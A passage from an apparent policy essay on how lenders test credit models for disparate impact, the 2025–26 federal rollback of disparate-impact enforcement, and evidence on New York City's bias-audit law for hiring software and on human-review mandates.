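The staff then review the input variables, removing protected characteristics and asking whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Race would be red, and a history of missed payments would be green. Time at the current address might be yellow,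 because it reflects stability but also separates homeowners from renters.

The staff then run a statistical test for proxies, checking whether any input correlates highly with a protected characteristic. In a segregated city, for example, a postal code can stand in for race. The variable review and the proxy test mainly guard against disparate treatment. A model can pass both and still refuse one group far more often than another, so the bank needs a separate test for disparate impact.

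That test requires knowing applicants' race. Lenders generally don't, except for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. Most estimate it from the applicant's surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two groups, that 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and that Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are (0.4 × 3) to (0.6 × 1), or two to one, which is a probability of about 67 percent. These estimates will often be wrong about individuals, but lenders use them only to estimate differences between groups.

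The staff can use these estimates to calculate the impact ratio, with approvals in place of hires. They may also calculate the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 670 and 640 and the standard deviation is 60, the difference is 0.5. The bank can use this measure before it has chosen a cut-off score. Lenders check both whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice and whether it could be due to chance.

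One lender in the study instead compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if the predictions did not widen the historical gap. This shows whether the model is accurate for each group, but it is a weak test of disparate impact. A model could refuse Black applicants much more often and still pass, even if another model would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

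### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the bank finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one variable, retrain the model, measure the result, put the variable back and try the next. A model with 20 variables yields 20 alternatives this way.

In the following invented example, Model A is the bank's original model and Model B is the version that leaves out time at the current address. The bank tests both on the same 10,000 applicants. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

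| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| White applicants approved | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 4,680 of 8,000 (58.5%) |
| Black applicants approved | 840 of 2,000 (42%) | 960 of 2,000 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.48 ÷ 0.585 = 0.82 |
| Expected defaults among those approved | 282 | 288 |

Each model approves 5,640 people. Model B approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white applicants, and the bank expects six more defaults. If each default costs $4,000, the change costs $24,000.

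Whether Model B counts as a viable alternative depends on how much accuracy the bank will give up. Its AUC is about 1.03 percent lower than Model A's. Some lenders in the study accepted a loss of 1 or 2 percent. Model B qualifies under a 2 percent limit but narrowly fails under a 1 percent limit. Other lenders accepted no loss, and one participant had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

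Another participant thought this inconsistent, because lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before they retrain it. A bank with the 2.5 percent limit would keep using Model A until its AUC fell to about 0.76, well below Model B's starting point. It is hard to see why the bank should accept that loss as a model ages but reject a smaller loss that narrows a racial gap.

Drop-one analysis works poorly on newer models with many overlapping variables. Removing the variable for time at the current address changes little if the age of the applicant's accounts gives the model much the same information. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest among those that perform nearly as well. One engineer found that a more modern debiasing method had far more effect than drop-one analysis. But the former regulator said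 companies generally do no more than drop or change variables.

### Why examinations change behaviour

Borrowers can sue lenders under the fair lending statutes, much as job applicants can sue employers under Title VII, but the participants said that examinations drove their work more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer said that the bank spends more time worrying about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that it searches for fairer models mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam.

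A bank can reasonably hope to avoid a lawsuit, which requires someone to suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and obtain evidence, but it cannot expect to avoid a routine examination. Examiners can look at internal records, including those on the search for alternatives. They can demand corrections without proving a violation, and escalate to formal enforcement if the bank does not comply. This gives the bank a reason to fix problems early, when it is relatively cheap and private. Some AI developers have recently given outside evaluators a comparable place inside the company.

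The prospect of an exam also strengthens the fair lending staff's case with their colleagues. Without it, they would be asking a profitable division to give up some revenue on principle alone. One lawyer recalled that whenever a settlement with another lender became public, the team used it to argue for higher standards. So enforcement still matters, because it backs up supervision with a threat and gives staff examples to cite.

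Employment law relies on applicants to notice discrimination. The EEOC's case against iTutor, a tutoring company whose software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, began when a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few applicants would think of trying this, and it exposes only a simple rule, such as an age cutoff. An applicant could not find a flaw like Model A's by changing one answer, because it appears only in the results for thousands of people.

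Investigators also have difficulty getting evidence. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports a search of legal databases and agency records for US civil actions against discriminatory algorithms, which found 15 that met its criteria, across employment, housing, insurance and other fields. The search probably missed some unpublished cases, but even several times as many would be few compared with the number of firms that use such tools. The unsolved problems the paper identifies include getting information about the algorithm and finding an alternative that is equally accurate and less discriminatory. A lender's staff can work on the second problem directly because they have the model and the data, and an examiner can ask to see what they did.

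Lending and employment differ in more than supervision. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. An employer rarely has such a clear measure of whether it hired the right person, and it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Banks are also large, wealthy and used to regulation. Examiners might therefore achieve less in employment than they did in lending, though probably more than waiting for complaints would.

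### What the departments cannot do

Fair lending staff advise business executives, who make the final decision. An executive can reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Several participants described this arrangement, and one called the arguments about how much performance loss is acceptable "the source of half of my misery in life". The law gives executives discretion, because a lender may keep a practice with a disparate impact if it serves a legitimate business need. One lawyer did not think the bank was expected to make unprofitable decisions.

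Testing methods vary so much that a participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer doubted having seen two institutions test in exactly the same way. Regulators never specified a metric or an acceptable loss of accuracy. Practice converged where they did give guidance. For example, the surname-and-address method spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, described it in a 2014 paper. But a fixed standard could have stopped the more ambitious lenders from experimenting. The lack of one allowed one lender to search thousands of models and another to skip statistical tests on many of its models because their inputs were ordinary credit data.

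Lenders also do little beyond what examiners look for. An engineer said that firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics. Some departments put more effort into explaining disparities than reducing them. When a model has a disparate impact, staff often prepare a memo for the regulator that lists the variables, the test results and the reasons for rejecting any alternative. Examiners have to be able to tell whether such a memo reflects a serious search for alternatives or a token one.

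Lawyers' caution limits the work. Many lenders bar the engineers who build a model from seeing applicants' race or even the test results, because using race to build the model might count as disparate treatment. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, because someone who tested 150 versions could infer the demographic data.

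Lawyers also worry that testing creates evidence. One told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. A test that reveals a disparity can help a plaintiff, especially if the firm then does nothing, so a firm that isn't required to test may prefer not to know. Routine examinations counteract this incentive by making it risky not to test, but the incentive returns when regulators stop asking about testing.

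### The federal retreat

In 2025, federal regulators began dropping their reviews for disparate impact, which is by nature a statistical finding. Before changing any regulation, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases in supervision or enforcement on statistical evidence alone, which essentially ended its disparate-impact review. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The CFPB confirmed to Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer uses the doctrine in supervision or enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

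On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a formal rule removing the "effects test" that Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised for decades. The bureau also stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, as it explains on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on July 21.

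Home loans still have separate protection. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the new rule does not affect that Act. The Act generally does not cover credit cards and car loans, so the rule changes much more for them. A legal analysis published by Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, warns lenders not to abandon disparate impact testing altogether, because they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

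Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Housing and community groups filed the first in Washington in May with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS sells statistical analysis to clients including financial institutions, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Their involvement suggests that fair lending law created an industry with its own reasons to defend the duty, and that these companies expect lenders to buy less testing without it.

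The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs in the first lawsuit did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts an appeal, probably as far as the Supreme Court, and says the court's conservative majority may well rule that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

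The CFPB's rule is part of a wider policy. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

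The housing rules have changed repeatedly. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a regulation on proving disparate impact in 2013 and rewrote it in 2020, but a judge blocked the new version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation and leaving the matter to the courts, and it does not appear to have finalised the proposal. HUD reasoned that, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. By the same reasoning, courts owe no deference to the CFPB's new reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

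In employment, the EEOC's own chair, Andrea Lucas, asked for the Justice Department opinion that declared the agency's guidelines unconstitutional, the law firm Jackson Lewis reports. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. But applicants who relied on the agency to investigate have lost much of the benefit of a doctrine that is still in the statute. The EEOC had used the doctrine recently. Burrows points to a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test it could not show was related to the job. The EEOC filed that case during Trump's first term.

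The president's order says that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. The interviews suggest that in lending the presumption was, if anything, too easy to overcome. Lenders justified disparities by pointing to lost profit or common industry practice, some refused any loss of accuracy, and participants said regulators generally accepted such reasons. The order also objects more broadly that the government should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. Evidence about how well lenders comply cannot settle that disagreement about what the law should aim for.

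### How much depends on political support

Examinations changed lenders' behaviour most, but they were also the easiest part of the system to withdraw. Because examiners have wide discretion over what to look for, they can raise their expectations without a new law, and a new administration can lower them just as quickly. The CFPB did so with only a memo. Changing Regulation B took a formal proposal, tens of thousands of comments and a final rule that plaintiffs can challenge. The statutory right to sue is even harder to remove, although participants said it influenced them less.

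Supervision is also confidential. Black and colleagues observe that confidentiality may help lenders speak candidly to examiners, but it keeps researchers and the public from seeing what supervision achieves. Supporters of supervision therefore have little evidence to defend it, and outsiders may not notice when it stops.

Courts can protect the CFPB's existence more easily than its supervision of lenders. Three federal judges have ruled against the administration's attempt to cut off the agency's funding (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*), but a funded agency can still decide not to examine lenders for disparate impact. If the Supreme Court decides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, a future administration would need Congress to change the law before it could restore the old expectations for credit cards and car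 loans.

It is too early to say whether the lenders' departments will outlast the examinations, because the interviews describe practice just before the retreat. Large lenders have trained staff, written procedures and continuing liability for mortgages, so many will probably keep some testing. A better measure of lasting capacity would be whether they still search for fairer credit card models, now that federal examiners no longer ask about them. The participants' account of their motives gives reason to doubt that they will.

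States could replace some of the federal pressure. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Their power over the largest banks is limited because federal law generally lets only federal regulators examine national banks. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that a state attorney general may sue a national bank under state fair lending law but may not supervise it.

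## The view that the mandates produce formality

Critics of bias audits and human review mandates expect most organisations to produce something like the token memo a lender can write for its examiner, because it costs less than a real search and satisfies the same rule. Few of these critics accuse employers of bad faith. They argue that when a law requires a visible procedure, such as a sign-off or a published ratio, organisations will carry it out even if no decision changes.

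### Symbols of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the argument by studying how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. The Act did not spell out how employers should comply, and agencies enforced it weakly. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) argues that employers responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. These showed respect for the law but left managers free to hire and promote much as before. Personnel specialists and lawyers spread these measures from firm to firm, partly because doing so made their own work more important.

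In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman described how judges increasingly treated an employer's anti-discrimination policy as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether the policy worked. By adopting these policies, employers in effect helped define the law meant to restrain them.

Edelman did not think such structures were always empty. She noted in the 1992 paper that an equal opportunity office can create a group of employees who push for its goals from inside. The fair lending staff at banks are such a group, though they said they won arguments mainly because examiners were coming.

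### Reviewers who approve everything and take the blame

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, made a related argument about individual reviewers in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). Wagner's examples include Facebook's content moderators and police officers who act on software that analyses airline passenger records. These people formally make the decision, but they may have so little time, information or freedom to disagree that they simply confirm the software's output. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" and proposes judging human involvement by the reviewer's working conditions. In its rules, Colorado now asks employers for evidence of several of these conditions, including time and expertise, but an employer could still record more time than the reviewer spent on a file.

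In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when such a system fails, its human operators can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had led them to believe that an open valve was shut.

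In hiring, a recruiter who approved 300 rejections in ten minutes would be the obvious person to blame if they turned out to be discriminatory. She probably wouldn't owe damages, because Title VII generally makes the employer liable, not individual employees. But the employer could discipline her and keep the tool, and the developer could say that a person made every decision. Elish's case studies show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does.

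### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that human oversight rules can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Green's argument has four main premises, of which the first three are empirical.

| Premise | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Governments permit risky tools on the condition that a person oversees them | Reading the policies |
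| People cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing and correcting a tool's mistakes | Experiments and records of real reviews |
| The promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt flawed tools they would otherwise have rejected, and shifts blame to front-line staff | Knowing what agencies would have done without the promise |
| Governments should not use a flawed tool if its main safeguard does not work | A value judgement |

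Green concludes that an agency should have to justify a tool before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that justification.

If the second premise is true but the third is false, oversight rules are useless but not harmful. The third premise is also the hardest to test. *State v. Loomis* (2016) is consistent with it. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the company kept its formula secret. The court allowed this partly because judges would weigh the prediction alongside other information. But nobody can know whether the court would have banned the prediction if judges had lacked that discretion.

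The third premise is also weaker for private employers, who don't need permission to buy hiring software. The closest equivalent to such permission is California's exemption for tools with a qualified reviewer, which gives employers a legal reason to present a tool as merely advisory.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the best-studied test of these arguments. It took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It tests Edelman's argument more directly than the other arguments because it requires an audit and a notice but no human review.

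The law covers employers and employment agencies that use a tool to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. It applies only when they use the tool's score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight could therefore argue that the law does not apply. The law places no duties on the tool's developer.

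A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool at least once a year. The auditor may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or developer. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Testing these combinations goes further than the federal guidelines, but the audit need not cover age or disability.

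The employer must publish the ratios on its website with the number of applicants in each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but under the rules employers don't have to offer one. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

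Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of New York City's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The groups in the example are small, but an employer with thousands of applicants and the same ratio could still publish the table and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to show that "culture fit" is related to the job.

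### What a passing ratio can hide

The rules let an auditor combine data from different jobs and from different employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Combining data can produce a passing ratio from jobs that all fail, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
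|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 20 of 40 (50%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 32 of 100 (32%) | 27 of 100 (27%) | 0.84 |

Women are selected at a lower rate than men for each job, and both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. But most of the women applied for job A, which has the higher selection rate, while most of the men applied for job B. This lifts the combined ratio above the threshold. With numbers this small, chance could explain either gap, but the same reversal can happen with far larger numbers.

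For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women. The ratio of those rates is 0.25, but the published audit would not show it.

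### How many employers published an audit

According to Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade publication found only five companies' results in the law's first few months. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic search, which came soon afterwards. In it, 155 student investigators looked through the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

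The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use a covered tool. Others may have given the score too little weight for the law to apply, or sent their notices by email. An employer might also be waiting for an auditor, have put the report in an obscure part of its website, or have decided that publishing was riskier than staying silent. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. Two employers could buy the same tool and use it differently, so that only one has to publish an audit.

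Employers also have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring such a case, and publishing gives the employer no legal protection. An employer that dislikes its results could change how much weight it gives the score and conclude that it no longer has to publish them.

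This may be one reason the early reports looked so favourable. About 96 percent of the ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.80. They conclude that the law prevents researchers from knowing whether it is reducing discrimination, increasing it or merely making it harder to monitor.

Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the auditing business, conducted between July and December 2023, suggest how the scope became so narrow. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which reports the interviews, concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their own tools exempt. In explaining its rules, the city confirmed that it had revised the definition after public comments, saying it did so to "ensure greater focus", though it later broadened the technical part.

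Auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and developers, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some saw their role as helping clients reduce discrimination, but the law required only a report from them. The interviews cover only the law's first months, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the rules. Still, their account fits Edelman's theory closely, because the law left important terms open and the organisations it regulated helped to define them.

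### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use applicant-tracking software. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights.

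At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53 percent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier sample, where 96 percent of ratios were above 0.80, because each audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports averaged about 30 each, and if each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.80, about 70 percent of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. So employers did publish some unfavourable figures, and the audits were not pure public relations. The low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not in overall comparisons of men with women.

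The quality of the data is a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 45, and the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50 percent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90. Another 40 applicants did not state their race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 of 140, or 32 percent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21.

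Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever the audits gave the necessary figures, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that assigning all the missing applicants to one group is unrealistic. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

Some audits revealed nothing about how the tool treats people. The rules allow an employer with too little real data to use test data, and about 16 percent of the reports did. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. Even when the data were real, readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers posted identical results, apparently because their reports shared an underlying analysis.

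The audits were supposed to be annual, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed. An applicant who read such a report would reasonably think the auditor had shown the tool to be fair.

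### How the city enforced the law

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the agency responsible, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

One likely reason is that complaints did not reach the department. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public hotline, and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misdirected 75 percent of the calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had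 allegedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. City staff had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, although they had an arrangement to consult it.

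Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified these 32 companies as having published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had at least partly complied and left out those that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that seldom receives complaints and checks only published audits would see little evidence either way. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had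 found.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech before an October 2026 City Council hearing on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 so far.

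### What an audit of one employer misses

Even a careful audit of one employer cannot show what happens to applicants across the labour market. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

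Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no differences that would prompt scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found that about 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.80 and unlikely to be due to chance. These positions tended to be popular and received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 15 percent of applications.

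Some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance, so the researchers used a stricter statistical test. Without it, 17.6 percent of positions would have failed for Black applicants. The results probably understate the problem, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race. The company also tried to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it had funded found that the seven models they inspected were trained to avoid adverse impact. Particular jobs could still show disparities despite that effort and the favourable combined ratio. The city's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address the difference between combined results and results for individual jobs, and its example merges several employers' data into one table.

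The same software can also reject a person for every position they apply to. Among applicants to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any. The software rejected about 42 percent of applications on average, so only about 3 percent of these applicants would have been rejected all four times if the results were independent. Among applicants to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time. Different employers' models used the same game results, and applicants could take the games only once every 330 days. No single employer's impact ratios would reveal this pattern, and it may be legal if the people affected share no protected characteristic.

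The software may not have caused all of these repeated rejections. Weaker applicants would fail more often than chance predicts under almost any competent system, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so the experiment could not show how often employers reject the same weak candidates.

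For a more informative simulation, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing among related jobs would need to apply to about 25 positions to have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the results were independent.

### Whether audits or the law failed

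Defenders of audits can reply that New York City's law was not a fair test of them. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those that publish an audit can keep using the tool whatever its impact ratios. The city hardly checked compliance for the first two years. A law with these weaknesses would probably have failed whatever procedure it required, so its failure is weak evidence about audits in general.

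The pymetrics study supports this reply. It used the same four-fifths calculation as the city's audits and found disparities that did not appear in the combined figures. It found them because the researchers had access to individual applications and separate results for each position, and the company could not overrule them. The calculation was adequate for detecting disparities, although it cannot establish whether a score predicts good work.

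Most of the law's academic critics also want to improve audits rather than abolish them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the agency, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate ratios for each position, and want legislators to consider giving independent researchers access to the data. Groves and colleagues call for clearer definitions and more accountability. But a public register alone would not solve the problem of scope, because an employer that considers itself exempt would submit nothing. The simplest solution is for the law to cover every tool that scores applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score.

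Followers of Edelman can reasonably reply that the law has a narrow scope and no minimum ratio because companies with an interest in a weak law helped to shape it, and that those companies would oppose a stronger one too. On this view, it matters little that a better law would work if legislatures rarely pass one. The fair lending rules show that a stronger system is possible, but also that a government can easily weaken it. The evidence from New York therefore supports the prediction that audit laws will produce formality when they let employers decide what is covered and rely on complaints for enforcement, but it doesn't support the broader claim that audits can't work.

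Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires written notice instead of audits, according to Cunningham and Witt. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. This could encourage employers to test their tools properly. It also creates the risk that Edelman described, because a judge could give an employer credit for running a test without asking what it found or whether the employer acted on it.

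## The view that notice and appeal matter even if review catches few errors

Some legal scholars argue that human review has purposes besides catching mistakes. They think a person whom an organisation turns down should be able to learn why and to respond, and that somebody should be answerable for the decision. On this view, a right to review can be more than a formality even if it reverses few decisions, and an applicant who loses her appeal may still have received much of what the law promised her.

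On this view, notice and appeal succeed when applicants get true reasons and a fair hearing, which the reversal rate doesn't measure. If reviewers uphold 98 of 100 rejections, the two reversals don't show whether the other 98 applicants got either. Evidence can still count against the view. By this standard, a notice fails if its reason is false or too vague to act on, and an appeal fails if it ends after the job has gone to someone else.

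### What the person in the process is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely explain what they want that person to do. It lists nine roles the person could play. Some improve the results, as when the person corrects errors or takes over after a breakdown. Others, such as giving reasons, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility or slowing the process down, could matter even if every result stayed the same.

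One example is MIDAS, the software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and charged them with fraud if they did not respond. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and a 44 percent error rate is still high. But the agency had not given people a real chance to answer, and many of them could have explained the mistake if they had known about the accusation.

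A person can also give reasons that software cannot. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data affected their opinions far more. Perceived legitimacy is a risky goal, because a plausible explanation can make a bad decision look fair. If a recruiter invents a reason for a score she does not understand, the applicant will contest that reason instead of the actual basis for the score.

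The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, software that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to data, and a human decision-maker shows respect just by being human. In the weak version, the decision-maker has to do something for the person, such as listen to circumstances that the data omit. Nominal review is a problem for the strong version, because it is hard to see how a recruiter who approves 300 rejections in ten minutes has shown respect to any of the applicants. The weak version avoids this problem, but it implies that software might protect dignity equally well if it could listen and respond.

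Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A reviewer who lacks these is the scapegoat that Elish described. Review meant to assign responsibility therefore requires much the same working conditions as review meant to correct errors.

### The right to contest

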